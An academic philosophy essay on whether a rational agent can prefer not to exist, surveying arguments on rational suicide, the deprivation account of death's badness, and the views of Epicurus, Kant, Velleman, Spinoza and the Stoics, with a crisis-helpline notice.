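# Can a rational agent prefer not to exist? Rational suicide, antinatalism and utility functions

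## What does it mean for a rational agent to prefer not to exist?

An agent is anything that has aims and chooses actions based on its beliefs. Agents usually want to go on existing. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether an agent could reason well and still prefer to stop existing. Decision theorists, who study how to choose when results are uncertain, face a more technical version of this question because they assign a number to every possible outcome of a choice, including outcomes in which the agent no longer exists.

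Most of the philosophical writing on this question is about suicide. The Stoics held that suicide could be appropriate when a life lacked the natural advantages a good life needs. Thomas Aquinas thought suicide contrary to natural self-love, and in the eighteenth century David Hume and Immanuel Kant took opposite sides on whether it is permissible. Michael Cholbi traces this history in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Suicide*. In *The Philosophy of Suicide*, Cholbi and Stellino (2026), who edited the Oxford handbook on the subject, count whether suicide can be a rational choice among the questions that only philosophy can address.

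If you are thinking of suicide, you can find free, confidential help now by phone, text, online chat or WhatsApp through Find A Helpline, a directory of services in over 150 countries. The International Association for Suicide Prevention recommends it in *If you're in crisis, help is available right now*.

### Four questions that people run together

Cholbi's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes four questions about suicide: whether it is ever rational, whether it is morally permitted, whether other people should try to prevent it, and what the law should say about it. The entry warns against assuming that an answer to one settles the others. Whether a rational agent can prefer not to exist is a version of the first question only.

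A suicide can be rational but morally wrong, or morally permissible but irrational (Cholbi 2022, *The Rationality of Suicide and the Meaningfulness of Life*). It might serve a person's own interests, for example, and still be wrong because it abandons children who depend on them. Libertarians, on the other hand, hold that people have a right to decide about their own lives, which includes the right to choose foolishly.

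Someone who finds another person about to end their life can seldom tell whether the choice is a considered one. Even a person who believes that suicide is sometimes rational therefore has good reason to intervene, since wrongly delaying a death is less serious than wrongly allowing one. Cholbi and Stellino note that legislatures or courts are considering assisted dying in countries as different as Ireland, Japan, South Africa and Portugal. These bodies must ask, among other things, whether a permissive law would expose old or disabled people to pressure. That danger could justify a strict law even if some individual's preference were beyond criticism.

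The psychiatrist David Clarke (1999), in *Autonomy, rationality and the wish to die*, describes a trend towards talking less about the morality of suicide and more about its rationality, as though answering the second question also answered the first. Pilpel and Amsel separate the two with a thought experiment. A healthy middle-aged woman, with achievements behind her and no dependants or mental disorder, decides to die because philosophical texts have persuaded her that life is meaningless. Many people would call this a bad mistake, but Pilpel and Amsel argue that her decision passes even demanding tests of rationality, so those tests cannot distinguish the suicides that are morally permissible. Cholbi (2012), in *What is Wrong with "What is Wrong with Rational Suicide"*, replies that the example does not undermine attempts to explain permissibility through rationality. Much depends on what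 "rational" means here, because her reasoning could be consistent even if the texts gave her no good reason to die.

### Two senses of "rational"

Philosophers use "rational" in two senses. The first is coherence among an agent's attitudes, which includes taking the means the agent believes their ends require. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023), Kiesewetter and Worsnip give the example of someone who intends to shop for groceries today and believes that this requires getting on a bike now, but does not intend to get on the bike. These attitudes are incoherent whether or not the shopping is worth doing. The second sense is responsiveness to good reasons. A person who bets their life savings on a horse race need not be incoherent, but there are strong reasons against the bet. Fogal gives the example of someone who spends a lifetime memorising telephone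 numbers, which would be an unreasonable way to live even if the person pursued the project with perfect consistency.

An observer can check an agent's coherence without knowing much about its situation or judging its aims. A preference for non-existence therefore does not, at first sight, count against an agent's rationality in the coherence sense, any more than a preference for telephone numbers does. Decision theory mostly uses this sense of rationality. Steele and Stefánsson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, describe the theory as a minimal account of rationality that leaves aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable.

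The reasons sense is harder to satisfy. It is also harder to apply, because one has to know what the agent's future is likely to hold and what the agent has grounds to believe about it. In an example from the philosopher John Broome, Lois has a piece of fish that contains salmonella. The salmonella is a decisive reason not to eat the fish, but Lois has no way of knowing about it, and nobody would call her irrational for eating it. Defenders of the reasons sense therefore usually count only the reasons that an agent's evidence makes available. A preference can then be rational but mistaken, because good evidence is sometimes misleading.

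Not everyone accepts that "rational" has two senses. Broome and T. M. Scanlon have reserved the word for coherence, and some philosophers think that one kind of rationality reduces to the other. We can address the present question without settling that dispute, so long as each argument makes clear which sense it uses. Kamm (2025), in *The Rationality of Suicide*, takes the two senses in turn, asking first whether suicide is consistent with a person's other beliefs and then what reasons, independent of consistency, count for or against it. She adds that reasons might justify a choice without requiring it. The question of whether a rational agent *can* prefer not to exist is only about justification.

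Mayo (1986), in *The concept of rational suicide*, holds that suicide, like any other action, is rational only if good reasons support it or it is in keeping with the agent's fundamental interests. Mayo also observes that defenders of rational suicide tend to equate a rational decision with a competent one. But a person can be competent, meaning able to understand and make a decision, and still decide badly.

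### Preferences, utilities and a walk in the rain

Decision theorists start from preferences, meaning an agent's rankings of outcomes and of risky prospects. A *utility function* is a numerical representation of those preferences, with higher numbers for outcomes that the agent prefers. The *expected utility* of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

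$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Here $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent does $A$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome. On the standard theory, the agent should choose the act with the highest total.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, Briggs illustrates this with the choice of whether to take an umbrella. A walker thinks the probability of rain is 0.6. Staying dry without carrying an umbrella has utility 10, staying dry while carrying one has utility 5, and getting wet has utility 0. Taking the umbrella guarantees the middle outcome, so its expected utility is 5. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

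Suppose the three utilities are 8, 4 and 2 instead. The outcomes keep the same order, but taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the advice reverses. The sizes of the gaps between utilities therefore matter, as well as their order. The 0 assigned to getting wet in the first version has no special meaning. Which number, if any, to assign to ceasing to exist (the "zero point") is a separate problem.

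Jeremy Bentham and other classical utilitarians understood utility as pleasure or happiness, but decision theorists today mostly treat it only as a measure of preference. In their terms, an agent prefers not to exist when it assigns higher utility to some outcome in which it no longer exists than to some outcome in which it continues. A claim that an agent prefers not to exist must therefore specify the alternative. An agent might rank its own end above a future of unrelieved torment but far below almost any ordinary life. Ranking it above *every* possible future would be a much stranger preference, and an argument that supports the first preference may not support the second.

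Accepting a risk of death is different from preferring not to exist. Someone who drives across town to see a friend accepts a tiny probability of dying on the road. Their choice shows only that the visit, even with that risk, has a higher expected utility for them than staying at home.

### Three kinds of non-existence

Ceasing to exist happens to a subject that already exists, whereas never existing happens to nobody. An agent can regret having come into existence, but it cannot choose never to have existed, because it must already exist to have preferences. Other people face that choice on behalf of someone who does not yet exist. Antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to bring people or sentient beings in general into existence, concerns their choice. It does not say, on its face, that anyone already alive should prefer to stop existing.

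Preferring a world with no one in it is a third kind of preference. An agent might prefer to stop existing while hoping that everyone else flourishes, or see nothing bad in an empty world while wanting very much to go on living in this one. Judging an empty world means judging the lives of everyone who could have lived in it, and one agent's preference about its own existence is poor evidence about those lives.

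Humans die whatever they decide, so, as Cholbi points out, someone who ends their life changes when they die and gives up time they could otherwise have expected to live. Only a being that ageing and disease could not kill would be choosing whether to cease to exist at all. The question also presupposes that death is the end, an assumption Kamm mostly makes too. A person who expects an afterlife is comparing two ways of existing, and may have no preference for non-existence.

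### Wanting an end, or accepting it for something else

Something has *final* value for an agent if the agent values it for its own sake, and *instrumental* value if the agent values it as a means to something else. People very rarely want death for its own sake. They want relief from pain, the safety of others, or some other result that they believe, rightly or wrongly, only death can bring. Cholbi's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry finds no compelling example of a person who sought death purely for its own sake.

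Many philosophers would deny that a soldier who shields comrades from an explosion, expecting to die, commits suicide, because the soldier foresees death without intending it. Others reply that when death is nearly certain, the soldier has endorsed it in the circumstances, even while wishing for another way. We can describe the soldier's preferences without settling that argument. The soldier most prefers that everybody lives, then that only the comrades live, and then that only the soldier lives. The soldier dies only in the second outcome, and prefers it to the third entirely because of what happens to the comrades. Saying that the soldier "prefers not to exist" would therefore be badly misleading.

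The soldier's reasons are *other-regarding*, but an agent may also have *self-regarding* reasons, which concern how their own life goes. The ranking is often similar in these cases. A person in great pain may rank life without the pain above everything else, and wish to die only because they believe they can't have such a life. If that belief is false, or if treatment makes it false, the preference loses its basis.

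Expected utility theory is neutral between the two kinds of reason. As Briggs notes, a parent can prefer giving up their own life to letting their child die, and the theory does not count this preference as irrational. Because of this neutrality, a utility function represents what an agent prefers but does not show what is good *for* the agent.

Some philosophers have tried to connect preference and well-being by holding that the best life for a person is the one they would most want if fully informed. Mark Overvold objected that this would make self-sacrifice impossible. A sacrifice has to be voluntary, informed and worse for the person than some alternative, but on this theory nothing a person does voluntarily and with full information could be worse for them. In *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, Heathwood (2011) replies that the theory should rank lives by adding up the satisfied and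 frustrated desires each would contain, not by which whole life the person prefers. In his example, someone wants to go cycling without knowing that it will rain. They want this more than anything else at the moment, but the afternoon would frustrate more desires than it satisfies, so going is not in their interest. If Heathwood is right, a person can knowingly prefer a life that is worse for them. The claim that an agent would be better off not existing is then separate from the claim that it prefers not to exist, and needs a theory of well-being to support it.

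### Ideal agents and people in distress

Decision theory describes an idealised agent that has coherent preferences and makes no errors in working out what follows from its beliefs. Philosophers often also stipulate that the agent is well informed and has stable aims. Any conclusion about such an agent, including that its preference not to exist is rational, is conditional on these assumptions.

A person in distress may meet none of these conditions. Clarke describes suicidal patients as hopeless, with a narrowed view of the available options, and very commonly ambivalent, meaning that they would rather live if they could find a better solution. The suicidal impulse often passes. Applying a conclusion about the ideal agent to such a person would assume that they meet the conditions, which is in doubt, and a mistake would be irreversible. A diagnosis of mental illness does not by itself make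 someone incapable of reasoning or of making their own decisions, so whether a particular person's judgement is sound has to be decided from evidence about that person.

The separation also matters for the theoretical question. No matter how often crisis distorts human judgement, this does not rule out a possible agent that could coherently, or for good reasons, rank its own end above some future. Whether such an agent is possible depends partly on whether non-existence can be compared with anything at all.

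## Can ceasing to exist be compared with living at all?

When people choose between two jobs, they can imagine how life would go for them in each. They cannot do the same with being dead, at least if death is the end, because nobody would be there for things to go well or badly for. Some philosophers conclude that preferring death is not so much a bad choice as a confused one. Their argument has four steps:

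1. A choice is rational only if the chooser can compare the state they would be in after one option with the state they would be in after the other.
2. A dead person is in no state at all, whether good, bad or neutral.
3. Someone choosing between life and death therefore has a state on one side of the comparison and nothing on the other.
4. A preference for death therefore cannot be rational.

Philosophers call the first step the *two-state requirement*, a name that Carley (2012), in *In Defence of Deciding to Die*, credits to Derek Parfit.

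### Epicurus, Devine and Cowley

The second step goes back to the Greek philosopher Epicurus (341–270 BC). He wrote in his *Letter to Menoeceus* that good and evil require awareness and that death removes all awareness: "when death is come, we are not". He wanted to console people who feared death, but his reasoning also applies to people who hope to gain something from it. He observed that people sometimes shun death as the greatest of evils and sometimes choose it as a respite, whereas the wise person neither scorns life nor fears its end.

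Steven Luper reconstructs the reasoning in *Death* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002). Only pleasant experiences are good in themselves for a person, and only painful experiences are bad in themselves. Anything else is good or bad for the person only if it causes such experiences. Being dead is not an experience and causes none, so it is neither good nor bad for the dead person. This conclusion does not cover the process of dying, which can hurt.

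Philip Devine (1978) objected that no one knows what being dead is like, so no one knows enough to prefer it. He called death "logically opaque". As Carley describes the confusion Devine had in mind, people who try to imagine being dead tend to picture darkness or an endless sleep, but these are experiences that only a living person can have.

Christopher Cowley (2006) argued that when we call a choice rational, we are looking ahead to how it will turn out for the chooser. A person who dies by suicide has no future in which the choice could turn out well or badly, so Cowley thought that neither "rational" nor "irrational" applies to the choice. Pavelich (2020), in *Is it Possible to be Better Off Dead*, defends a similar position and reads Cowley as claiming that non-existence has no value of any kind for the person who has died, not even a neutral value of zero.

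Cowley's conclusion follows from the premises better than step 4 does. If one side of a comparison is missing, the comparison cannot favour either side. Carley describes a terminally ill patient whose doctor offers a very painful treatment that might save their life. The two-state requirement would leave both accepting and refusing without rational support, although Carley thinks it would oblige the patient to accept, since refusing leaves no state to assess. It is hard to believe that neither choice has rational support. Someone who takes an antibiotic for a dangerous infection seems to do so because living is better for them than dying, and if the two-state requirement were true, this could not be their reason.

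The argument also covers only what is good for the chooser. People who write wills are planning for a time when they will not exist, and as Carley notes, few would call them irrational. Pavelich accepts that people can compare a world in which they exist with one in which they do not, for the sake of family or friends. So even if the argument is sound, an agent could coherently rank an outcome in which it no longer exists above one in which it does, though not for its own sake.

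### Comparing a shorter life with a longer one

Most philosophers have rejected the two-state requirement, according to Cholbi's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. The main reply comes from the American philosopher Richard Brandt. In *The Morality and Rationality of Suicide* (1975), he argued that the person chooses between *world-courses*, meaning whole possible futures, rather than between being alive and being dead. Death comes early in one of these futures and later in the others.

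Everyone dies eventually, so all of these futures include being dead, and the agent only has to weigh the extra life that a longer future contains. Even an agent that ageing and disease could not kill would be comparing lives, one finite and one endless. Luper defended this reply in 2009. Epicurus himself seems to compare lives this way when he writes that the wise prefer the most pleasant time to the longest, just as they choose the more pleasant food over the larger portion.

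Brandt holds that the rational world-course is the one the person would choose "under conditions of optimal use of information", with all their desires taken into account. This test is demanding, and Brandt discusses how depression can distort the decision.

The *deprivation account* uses the same comparison to explain why death is usually bad. It is the view that death is bad for someone to the extent that it takes away a future that would have been good overall. We can write this as a subtraction:

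$$D = V(\text{longer life}) - V(\text{shorter life})$$

Here $V$ is how good a whole life is for the person who lives it. If $D$ is positive, death has deprived the person of something good. If it is negative, the additional life would have made the whole worse for them.

Luper illustrates this with Hilda, who dies painlessly at 25. In one version, had she lived, she would have prospered for 25 more years and then suffered for five. In the other, she would have fared badly for 25 years and then fairly well for five. Luper gives no numbers, but we can suppose that a good year counts as 4, a bad year as −4, and that Hilda's first 25 years were good.

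| | First 25 years | Next 25 years | Last 5 years | Longer life | Shorter life | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good future | 100 | 100 | −20 | 180 | 100 | 80 |
| Bad future | 100 | −100 | 20 | 20 | 100 | −80 |

Hilda's first 25 years appear in both lives and cancel out, so $D$ is the value of the thirty years she does not get. In the good version her death is a serious loss, despite the hard years at the end. In the bad version it is not a loss on balance, although her longer life would still have been good overall.

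These results depend on specifying the whole future in advance. Nobody aged 25 knows what the next thirty years will hold, and a future that looks bad may improve with treatment, help from other people or a change of circumstances. The example shows that the comparison makes sense, but it does not show that anyone could make it in practice.

### Does the comparison treat death as a state after all?

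The table has no entry for Hilda's welfare after her death. Luper insists that a living person whose goods and evils exactly offset each other has a welfare level of zero, but a corpse, like a bag of concrete, has no welfare level at all.

Counting the years after death as zero, rather than leaving them out, doesn't change the total value of a life, but it does change the average. Hilda's shorter life averages 4 units a year if the count stops when she dies, but about 1.8 if we add thirty years at zero. The deprivation account does not need those thirty years, so it avoids treating death as a neutral condition that the person is in. Pavelich, following Cowley, regards treating death that way as a basic mistake.

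If Hilda's death is bad for her, when is it bad? She was doing well before it, and afterwards she no longer exists to be doing badly. Luper sets out Fred Feldman's reply that there need not be any moment at which she is worse off. On this view, her death is bad for her in that her lifetime total is lower than it would have been, and this is true timelessly, in the way that 6 is less than 7.

Pavelich is unconvinced because he thinks a person must exist to be deprived of anything. He compares this with Kant's claim that existence is a condition for having properties, not itself a property. Suppose a woman is going blind while reading *Murder on the Orient Express*. Losing her sight before the last chapter would thwart her desire to know who did it. But if she dies before reaching it, the desire disappears with her, and in Pavelich's view she has missed nothing. Likewise, he argues that death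 does not relieve a toothache, because a person must exist to be relieved. He accepts that a death that ends agony can be a good thing, and denies only that it is good *for* the person who was in agony.

Defenders of the deprivation account can answer with Thomas Nagel's point that something can be good for us by preventing bad experiences. Luper gives the example of a patient made unconscious before surgery, which is good for the patient because of the pain it prevents, not because of anything the patient feels while unconscious. Pavelich could reply that the patient still exists during the operation, whereas a dead person does not. But this assumes that someone can benefit only if they exist when the bad experiences would have occurred, which his opponents deny. On their account, the person who benefits is the living Hilda, whose life could have been longer or shorter.

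The analogy with Kant does not refute the subtraction either, because the subtraction counts only what the years contain, not existence itself. The analogy is a better objection to Nagel's stronger claim that experience is valuable enough in itself to outweigh any evils that come with it. Luper rejects that claim on the simpler ground that people reasonably choose to be unconscious during surgery.

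Pavelich's position is consistent, but it implies that a happy child who dies painlessly in their sleep has lost nothing. Few people will accept this, and the world-course reply is a coherent alternative. It is still disputed whether the better of two lives is always better *for* someone in the sense Pavelich requires.

The deprivation account has its own problem with the word "harm". Most of us would have better lives if we were geniuses, but it is odd to say that not being a genius harms us. This matters for a theory of harm, but much less for an agent choosing between two futures, who only needs to know which is better.

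Devine's point about knowledge is harder to set aside. If death is the end, there is nothing that being dead is like, so there is no missing fact to discover. But a person who is unsure whether death is the end lacks relevant knowledge, and their comparison has to allow for the possibility of an afterlife. Even someone who is sure needs to know what the longer life would contain, so Brandt's reply still leaves a problem of knowledge, about life rather than death. What the longer life would contain depends on future events, on what the person and others do, and on desires the person may not have formed yet.

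Devine's warning also applies to how people picture death. Someone who thinks of it as rest or peace is comparing life with an experience that death does not provide. Cholbi notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that suicidal people sometimes believe they will go on having experiences after they die. A preference formed this way rests on a false belief, even though the person could have made a true comparison.

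### Why a life is not judged moment by moment

Hilda's total in the table is the sum of separate scores for each of her years. In the lecture notes *Matters of life and death*, Peter Carruthers gives a reason to distrust this method. Someone going through a hard period may prefer, at each moment, to be unconscious at that moment, but still not prefer to be unconscious for the whole period, because people have projects.

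Suppose that a book takes a writer 1,000 hours, that each hour is unpleasant enough to count as −1, and that having written the book is worth 3,000 to her. She would be happy to be unconscious for any single hour, because she could still finish the book. If she were unconscious for all 1,000, she would avoid 1,000 units of unpleasantness but would not have the book, leaving her 2,000 units worse off. If someone asked her about each hour separately, she would say every time that she would rather be unconscious, and her answers would give them the wrong idea of what she wants overall.

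Carruthers concludes that a person can have reason to go on living even if their life contains few satisfactions and they correctly expect this to continue. One has to ask what the person wants to do with their future as well as how it will feel.

Bernard Williams distinguished *conditional* desires, which assume that one will be alive, from *categorical* desires, which do not. Gorman (2016), in *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited*, gives the example of wanting to wear youthful clothes if one lives into one's nineties, which is no reason to live that long. Wanting to eat when hungry is similar, because it matters only if one will be around to get hungry. A categorical desire can help to settle whether to go on living. Luper's example is a father who wants his daughter to have a good start in life. He wants this whether or not he is there to see it, and it gives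 him a reason to live because he can help to bring it about.

Williams thought that a "nexus of projects" usually keeps people going, so not everyone needs one great purpose. A person who loses one project may be sustained by others, or by "the mere hope of other things". Lacking categorical desires also does not amount to preferring death. An agent whose desires were all conditional would lack Williams's kind of reason to continue, but it would need some further reason, such as suffering ahead, to prefer the shorter life.

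A person's current desires are an incomplete guide to what a longer life would offer, because people also acquire new desires. Luper considers someone who tries to make death harmless by giving up every desire that death could thwart, so that "let my project succeed" becomes "if I am alive, let my project succeed". The strategy fails because death can also prevent a person from forming new desires they would have satisfied.

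Philosophers disagree about whether an agent's future desires affect what is rational for it now. Carruthers distinguishes a present-based conception of prudence, on which only current goals matter, from a time-neutral one, on which future goals matter too. He imagines a smoker who cares neither about lung cancer nor about their own future wants. A time-neutral theorist can call the smoking irrational because the smoker will regret it. Similarly, if a depressed person sees no point in living and doesn't care about the desires they will have later, a time-neutral theorist will say that those desires still count. Carruthers adds that a present-based theorist can often reach the same verdict, because people in this position normally have false beliefs about their future.

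### Reasons that justify without requiring

So far we have assumed that one of the two lives is better and that a rational agent must choose it. Frances Kamm questions this in her chapter on the rationality of suicide. She considers what she calls categorical reasons, whose presence or absence bears on whether to go on living. They include meaning in life and psychological connectedness, which is the links of memory, intention and character between a person now and the same person later. *The Rationality of Suicide and the Meaningfulness of Life* likewise separates reasons of meaning from reasons of well-being. A person may see a point in putting effort into their own future even if they don't expect to enjoy it much.

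Kamm then discusses three ways to combine the reasons on each side. The first is to add up the future goods and bads, as we did for Hilda. The second is to evaluate each life as a whole. These two approaches give the same answer if a whole life is worth exactly the sum of its parts, but their answers can differ if it also matters how the parts fit together. The third is a *prudential prerogative*, a permission not to choose what would be best for oneself.

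Gorman's *Living Your Best Life* examines the version of the prerogative in Kamm's book *Almost Over* (2020). This version allows a person to give up a greater good only to avoid a very serious personal burden, so it would make no sense to choose death over minor surgery. How much suffering a person can reasonably refuse depends on how it compares with the good that would follow, and even terrible suffering can be worth enduring if that good is great enough.

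Gorman tests the three approaches on two imaginary women, Amani and Beatriz. Both are 80 and have an injury that will soon be fatal without an operation. The operation is certain to work, but the recovery will be long and excruciating. Ten very good years will follow. Amani has overcome many difficulties in her life and sees the operation as the next one. Beatriz has built her life around the peace and comfort that her parents did hard physical work to give her.

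Adding up future goods and bads gives the same answer for both women, because both face the same recovery and the same ten years. Evaluating their lives as wholes could give different answers, because a painful struggle fits Amani's life but not Beatriz's. Under the prudential prerogative, each woman could reasonably choose either way, even against the life that would be best for her as an individual.

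Gorman objects to this last result, asking what reason Amani could have to refuse the operation if it leads to the best life for her. The idea of a prerogative comes from ethics, where Kamm thinks that people are permitted to go for a bicycle ride instead of spending the morning volunteering. In that case, a person's own projects compete with the good of others. When only the person's own good is at stake, it is hard to see what competes with it. Kamm replies that nobody has a duty to maximise the goodness of their own life. Gorman prefers to evaluate lives as wholes by asking which one the person would choose if they fully appreciated what each would be like, which is close to Brandt's test.

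The objection assumes that one life is best. Kamm's chapter also discusses *parity*, and if two lives are on a par, this assumption is false. Two options are on a par when neither is better but they are not equally good. Suppose someone can't rank a career in music above or below a career in law. If the two were equally good, a slightly higher salary in law would make law the better choice. For most people the higher salary would not settle the matter, so the careers were not equal. Ruth Chang, who introduced the term, argues that such options are still comparable, although neither is better than, worse than or equal to the other.

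A short life and a longer one can differ as much as two careers do, especially if the longer one mixes great goods with great suffering. If they are on a par, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal, an agent's reasons can justify either choice without requiring it. This differs from a prerogative, which would allow the agent to choose the worse life. Parity is awkward for decision theory because a utility function must give two outcomes either the same number or different ones. If the two lives are on a par, a person can also have sufficient reason to go on living without first establishing that the longer life will be better.

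## Does being rational, or highly intelligent, commit an agent to staying alive?

An agent may be able to compare a shorter life with a longer one and still have no rational way to choose the shorter, just as a person can understand two contradictory claims but can't rationally believe both. Immanuel Kant and Baruch Spinoza each thought it similarly irrational for an agent to try to end its own existence. If either is right, no agent that reasons well could prefer not to exist, however bad its prospects.

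### Kant's practical contradiction

Kant thought that moral duties are requirements of reason, so for him violating a duty is also irrational. The Ethics of Suicide Digital Archive's *Immanuel Kant* collects his main arguments about suicide. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he imagines a man in despair who decides, out of self-love, to shorten his life if it threatens more evil than satisfaction. Kant objects that self-love exists to further life, so a law of nature by which the same feeling destroyed life would contradict itself. Cholbi (2017), in *Dignity and Assisted Dying*, notes that few commentators find this compelling. Even if self-love has a purpose, it could protect life in most circumstances and not in others without contradiction.

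Kant's more influential argument is about the will. In his lectures on ethics he called it "self-contradictory" to use a free will to destroy that same will. With the help of Cholbi's reconstruction, we can set out the argument like this:

1. A rational agent chooses its own ends, and things such as comfort or success have value for it because it has chosen them.
2. The capacity to choose therefore has a different kind of worth from the things an agent chooses. Kant says that the capacity has *dignity* and the things have a *price*. An agent may exchange one thing with a price for another, but may not exchange something with dignity for anything.
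3. An agent that ends its life to escape suffering gives up its capacity to choose in return for something with a price.
4. It therefore uses its authority as a chooser to destroy the source of that authority.

A rational agent can choose to die without contradicting itself, just as an official can use the powers of an office to resign and give up those powers. Kant would answer that the official still has duties after resigning, whereas a person who dies withdraws from all duties, and he thought nobody could have the authority to do that. Paul Edwards, writing in Philosophy Now, replies that this confuses a duty to do my duty as long as I am alive with a duty to go on living as long as possible. The first does not imply the second, just as a doctor's duty to treat patients well does not imply a duty never to retire.

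A more damaging objection is to step 1. Klampfer (2001), in *Suicide, Euthanasia and Human Dignity*, argues that "source of value" can mean either what confers value on a thing or the features that make it valuable. Kant needs the first meaning, on which relief from pain is good only because a rational agent has chosen it. But relief seems to be good because of what pain is like. A dog is better off without pain, even though it has not adopted relief as an end on the basis of any principle. If Klampfer is right, an agent that seeks relief is not relying on a value its own will created, and the contradiction in step 4 disappears.

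Kant did not think that reason demands survival in every circumstance. He said in his lectures that life "is not to be highly regarded for its own sake", and he admired people who defend their comrades to the death. He also left open whether smallpox inoculation was permissible, because it put a healthy person's life at risk. His argument rules out choosing death to gain a benefit or escape a harm, but not every ranking in which an agent prefers its own end to some alternative.

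### Velleman on the value of a person

The American philosopher David Velleman has defended a modern version of Kant's argument that does not depend on the idea that choosing things makes them valuable. In *A Right of Self-Termination?* (1999), he recalls visiting another university as he began a year of chemotherapy. One of his hosts, cigarette in hand, defended his right to live and die smoking rather than quit and merely survive. Velleman was offended, and later decided that this was because his host had treated benefits and harms as the only values at stake.

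Velleman starts from Stephen Darwall's account of well-being, in which a person's good is what it would be rational to want for that person's sake. A person's good therefore matters only if the person does: "What's good for you wouldn't matter if you didn't matter." The person's value cannot itself be a benefit to somebody, because then it would matter only if that somebody mattered, and the same question would arise again. Velleman concludes that there is a value *in* each person as well as the things that are good *for* them. He adds that it makes no sense to weigh a value against another value it depends on. For example, money is worth having for the sake of happiness, so it would be absurd to give up all one's happiness for money. He thinks that people who would trade their lives for benefits, or for relief from harm, make the same kind of mistake.

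Frances Kamm argued in Boston Review that death can benefit a person by preventing a worse life, and that someone whose whole life is focused on unbearable pain could "decline the honor of being a person". Velleman answers that an honour is a benefit, which its recipient can turn down, but a person's value is not a benefit to anyone. He makes an exception for Kamm's case because he thinks pain that takes over a whole life has already undermined the person's ability to choose any end except relief. He believes that what he calls dignity requires respect, but that this respect does not always require keeping someone alive.

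The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell heard Velleman defend this view in a talk and replied in *Suicide and the End of Persons* (2006). He argues that acting for a person's interests is acting for the person, so nothing is traded away. A sacrifice makes someone worse off, but if a shorter life really would be better for a person, choosing it for that reason is a way of caring about them. It would be strange to want their life to go worse for their own sake. The comparison with money does not help Velleman, because relief from suffering is not a means to the person in the way that money is a means to happiness.

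This objection seems logically right to me, but the two philosophers still agree about many cases. Velleman discussed a widow who sees no point in living after her husband's death and does not want to find one. He thought she ought to want new aims, because anyone who loved her would want them for her. Chappell agrees, because he thinks her life would go better if she lived through the grief and came to care about other things.

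Cholbi, who is sympathetic to Kant, accepts most of the argument but thinks it fails to cover two situations. In one, a person has permanently lost the capacity for rational choice, for instance through severe dementia. In the other, a person has permanently lost the ability to adopt any ends, so they are not trading their life for happiness or anything else. Cholbi says this kind of permanent loss is uncommon, though many people who think about suicide feel hopeless. Someone who feels hopeless is also badly placed to judge whether the feeling will last, as the example of the widow suggests.

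### Can anything destroy itself by its own nature?

Spinoza, a seventeenth-century Dutch philosopher, made a broader claim than Kant's. He thought that nothing, whether a person or a stone, could destroy itself by its own nature. The Ethics of Suicide Digital Archive's *Baruch Spinoza* reprints the part of his *Ethics* where he writes that a man can no more strive not to exist "from the necessity of his own nature" than something can come from nothing.

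Michael LeBuffe's *Spinoza's Psychological Theory* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001) sets out Spinoza's argument that reason requires self-preservation. Spinoza takes it as self-evident that only an external cause can destroy a thing, and infers that nothing can contain elements that would destroy it. Since he also thinks that every particular thing is an expression of power, he concludes that each thing, as far as it can, strives to persevere in its being. He holds that reason demands nothing contrary to nature, so it demands that people try to preserve themselves. If somebody does not, he thinks something outside them must have overcome them.

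A lit candle and a time bomb look like counterexamples to Spinoza's premise that nothing can destroy itself. Spinoza can reply that they are not really single things, or that the causes of their destruction count as external in his sense. But if he reclassifies every apparent case of self-destruction, the premise is true by definition, and we can't use it to determine whether an agent might destroy itself.

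LeBuffe also describes a gap in the argument that would remain even if the premise were true. A thing that does not strive to end itself need not strive to continue. An agent that wanted only to prove theorems, and had no attitude to its own survival, would be consistent with Spinoza's premise but not with his conclusion.

Some scholars think that Spinoza left room for a rational choice to die. Spinoza's example is Seneca, the Stoic philosopher whom the emperor Nero ordered to die and who, in Spinoza's words, accepted a lesser evil to avoid a greater one. MacLean-Evans (2023), in *External Conditions, Internal Rationality*, notes that Spinoza elsewhere says reason leads us to choose the lesser of two evils. Spinoza also denies that a thing is more perfect for having lasted longer. MacLean-Evans, following Steven Nadler, concludes that a choice can have external causes and still be rational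 in the circumstances. Other readers of Spinoza reject this conclusion. MacLean-Evans blames the circumstances and argues that societies should abolish oppressive conditions that leave a person with only such choices.

### The Stoic sage

The ancient Stoic philosophers gave almost the opposite answer to Kant's. Their model of a rational agent was the *sage*, who makes no errors of judgement and is therefore always virtuous. They held that virtue is the only good and is enough for happiness. Health, strength and freedom from pain are "in accordance with nature", which gives people a reason to choose them, but they are not strictly good.

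In *De Finibus*, Cicero explains that it is appropriate for someone to remain alive if most of their circumstances accord with nature, and to end their life if most are contrary to nature or will foreseeably become so. A sage could therefore have reason to die while perfectly happy, while everyone else, though wretched by Stoic standards, usually has reason to live. In the translation in the Ethics of Suicide Digital Archive's *Marcus Tullius Cicero*, vices "do not have the power of providing a reason for suicide". Cicero adds that non-sages are equally miserable either way, so their misery does not count in favour of dying.

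Oddly, this means that happiness does not affect the decision. The ancient writer Plutarch ridiculed the Stoics for it. If virtue is the only good, he thought, it is absurd to let health and pain decide whether a virtuous person should live. The Stoics could reply that virtue consists in choosing well among natural advantages and disadvantages, which Cicero calls the "material of wisdom". Someone who accepts this need not think the advantages are good in themselves, just as an archer can aim well without thinking the target is valuable.

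Kant argued that a Stoic sage with enough strength of mind not to fear death should see this as a reason to stay alive, because a being with such power over its own impulses is worth preserving. But a Stoic could accept that the sage has something worth preserving without agreeing that it outweighs everything else.

The Stoic doctrine is about an ideal agent, the sage. The Stoics doubted whether more than a handful of sages had ever lived, and nobody else could rely on the sage's judgement. The doctrine is useful here because it describes a perfectly rational agent without assuming that such an agent must want to survive. An opponent would need an argument like Kant's or Spinoza's to show that this description is incoherent.

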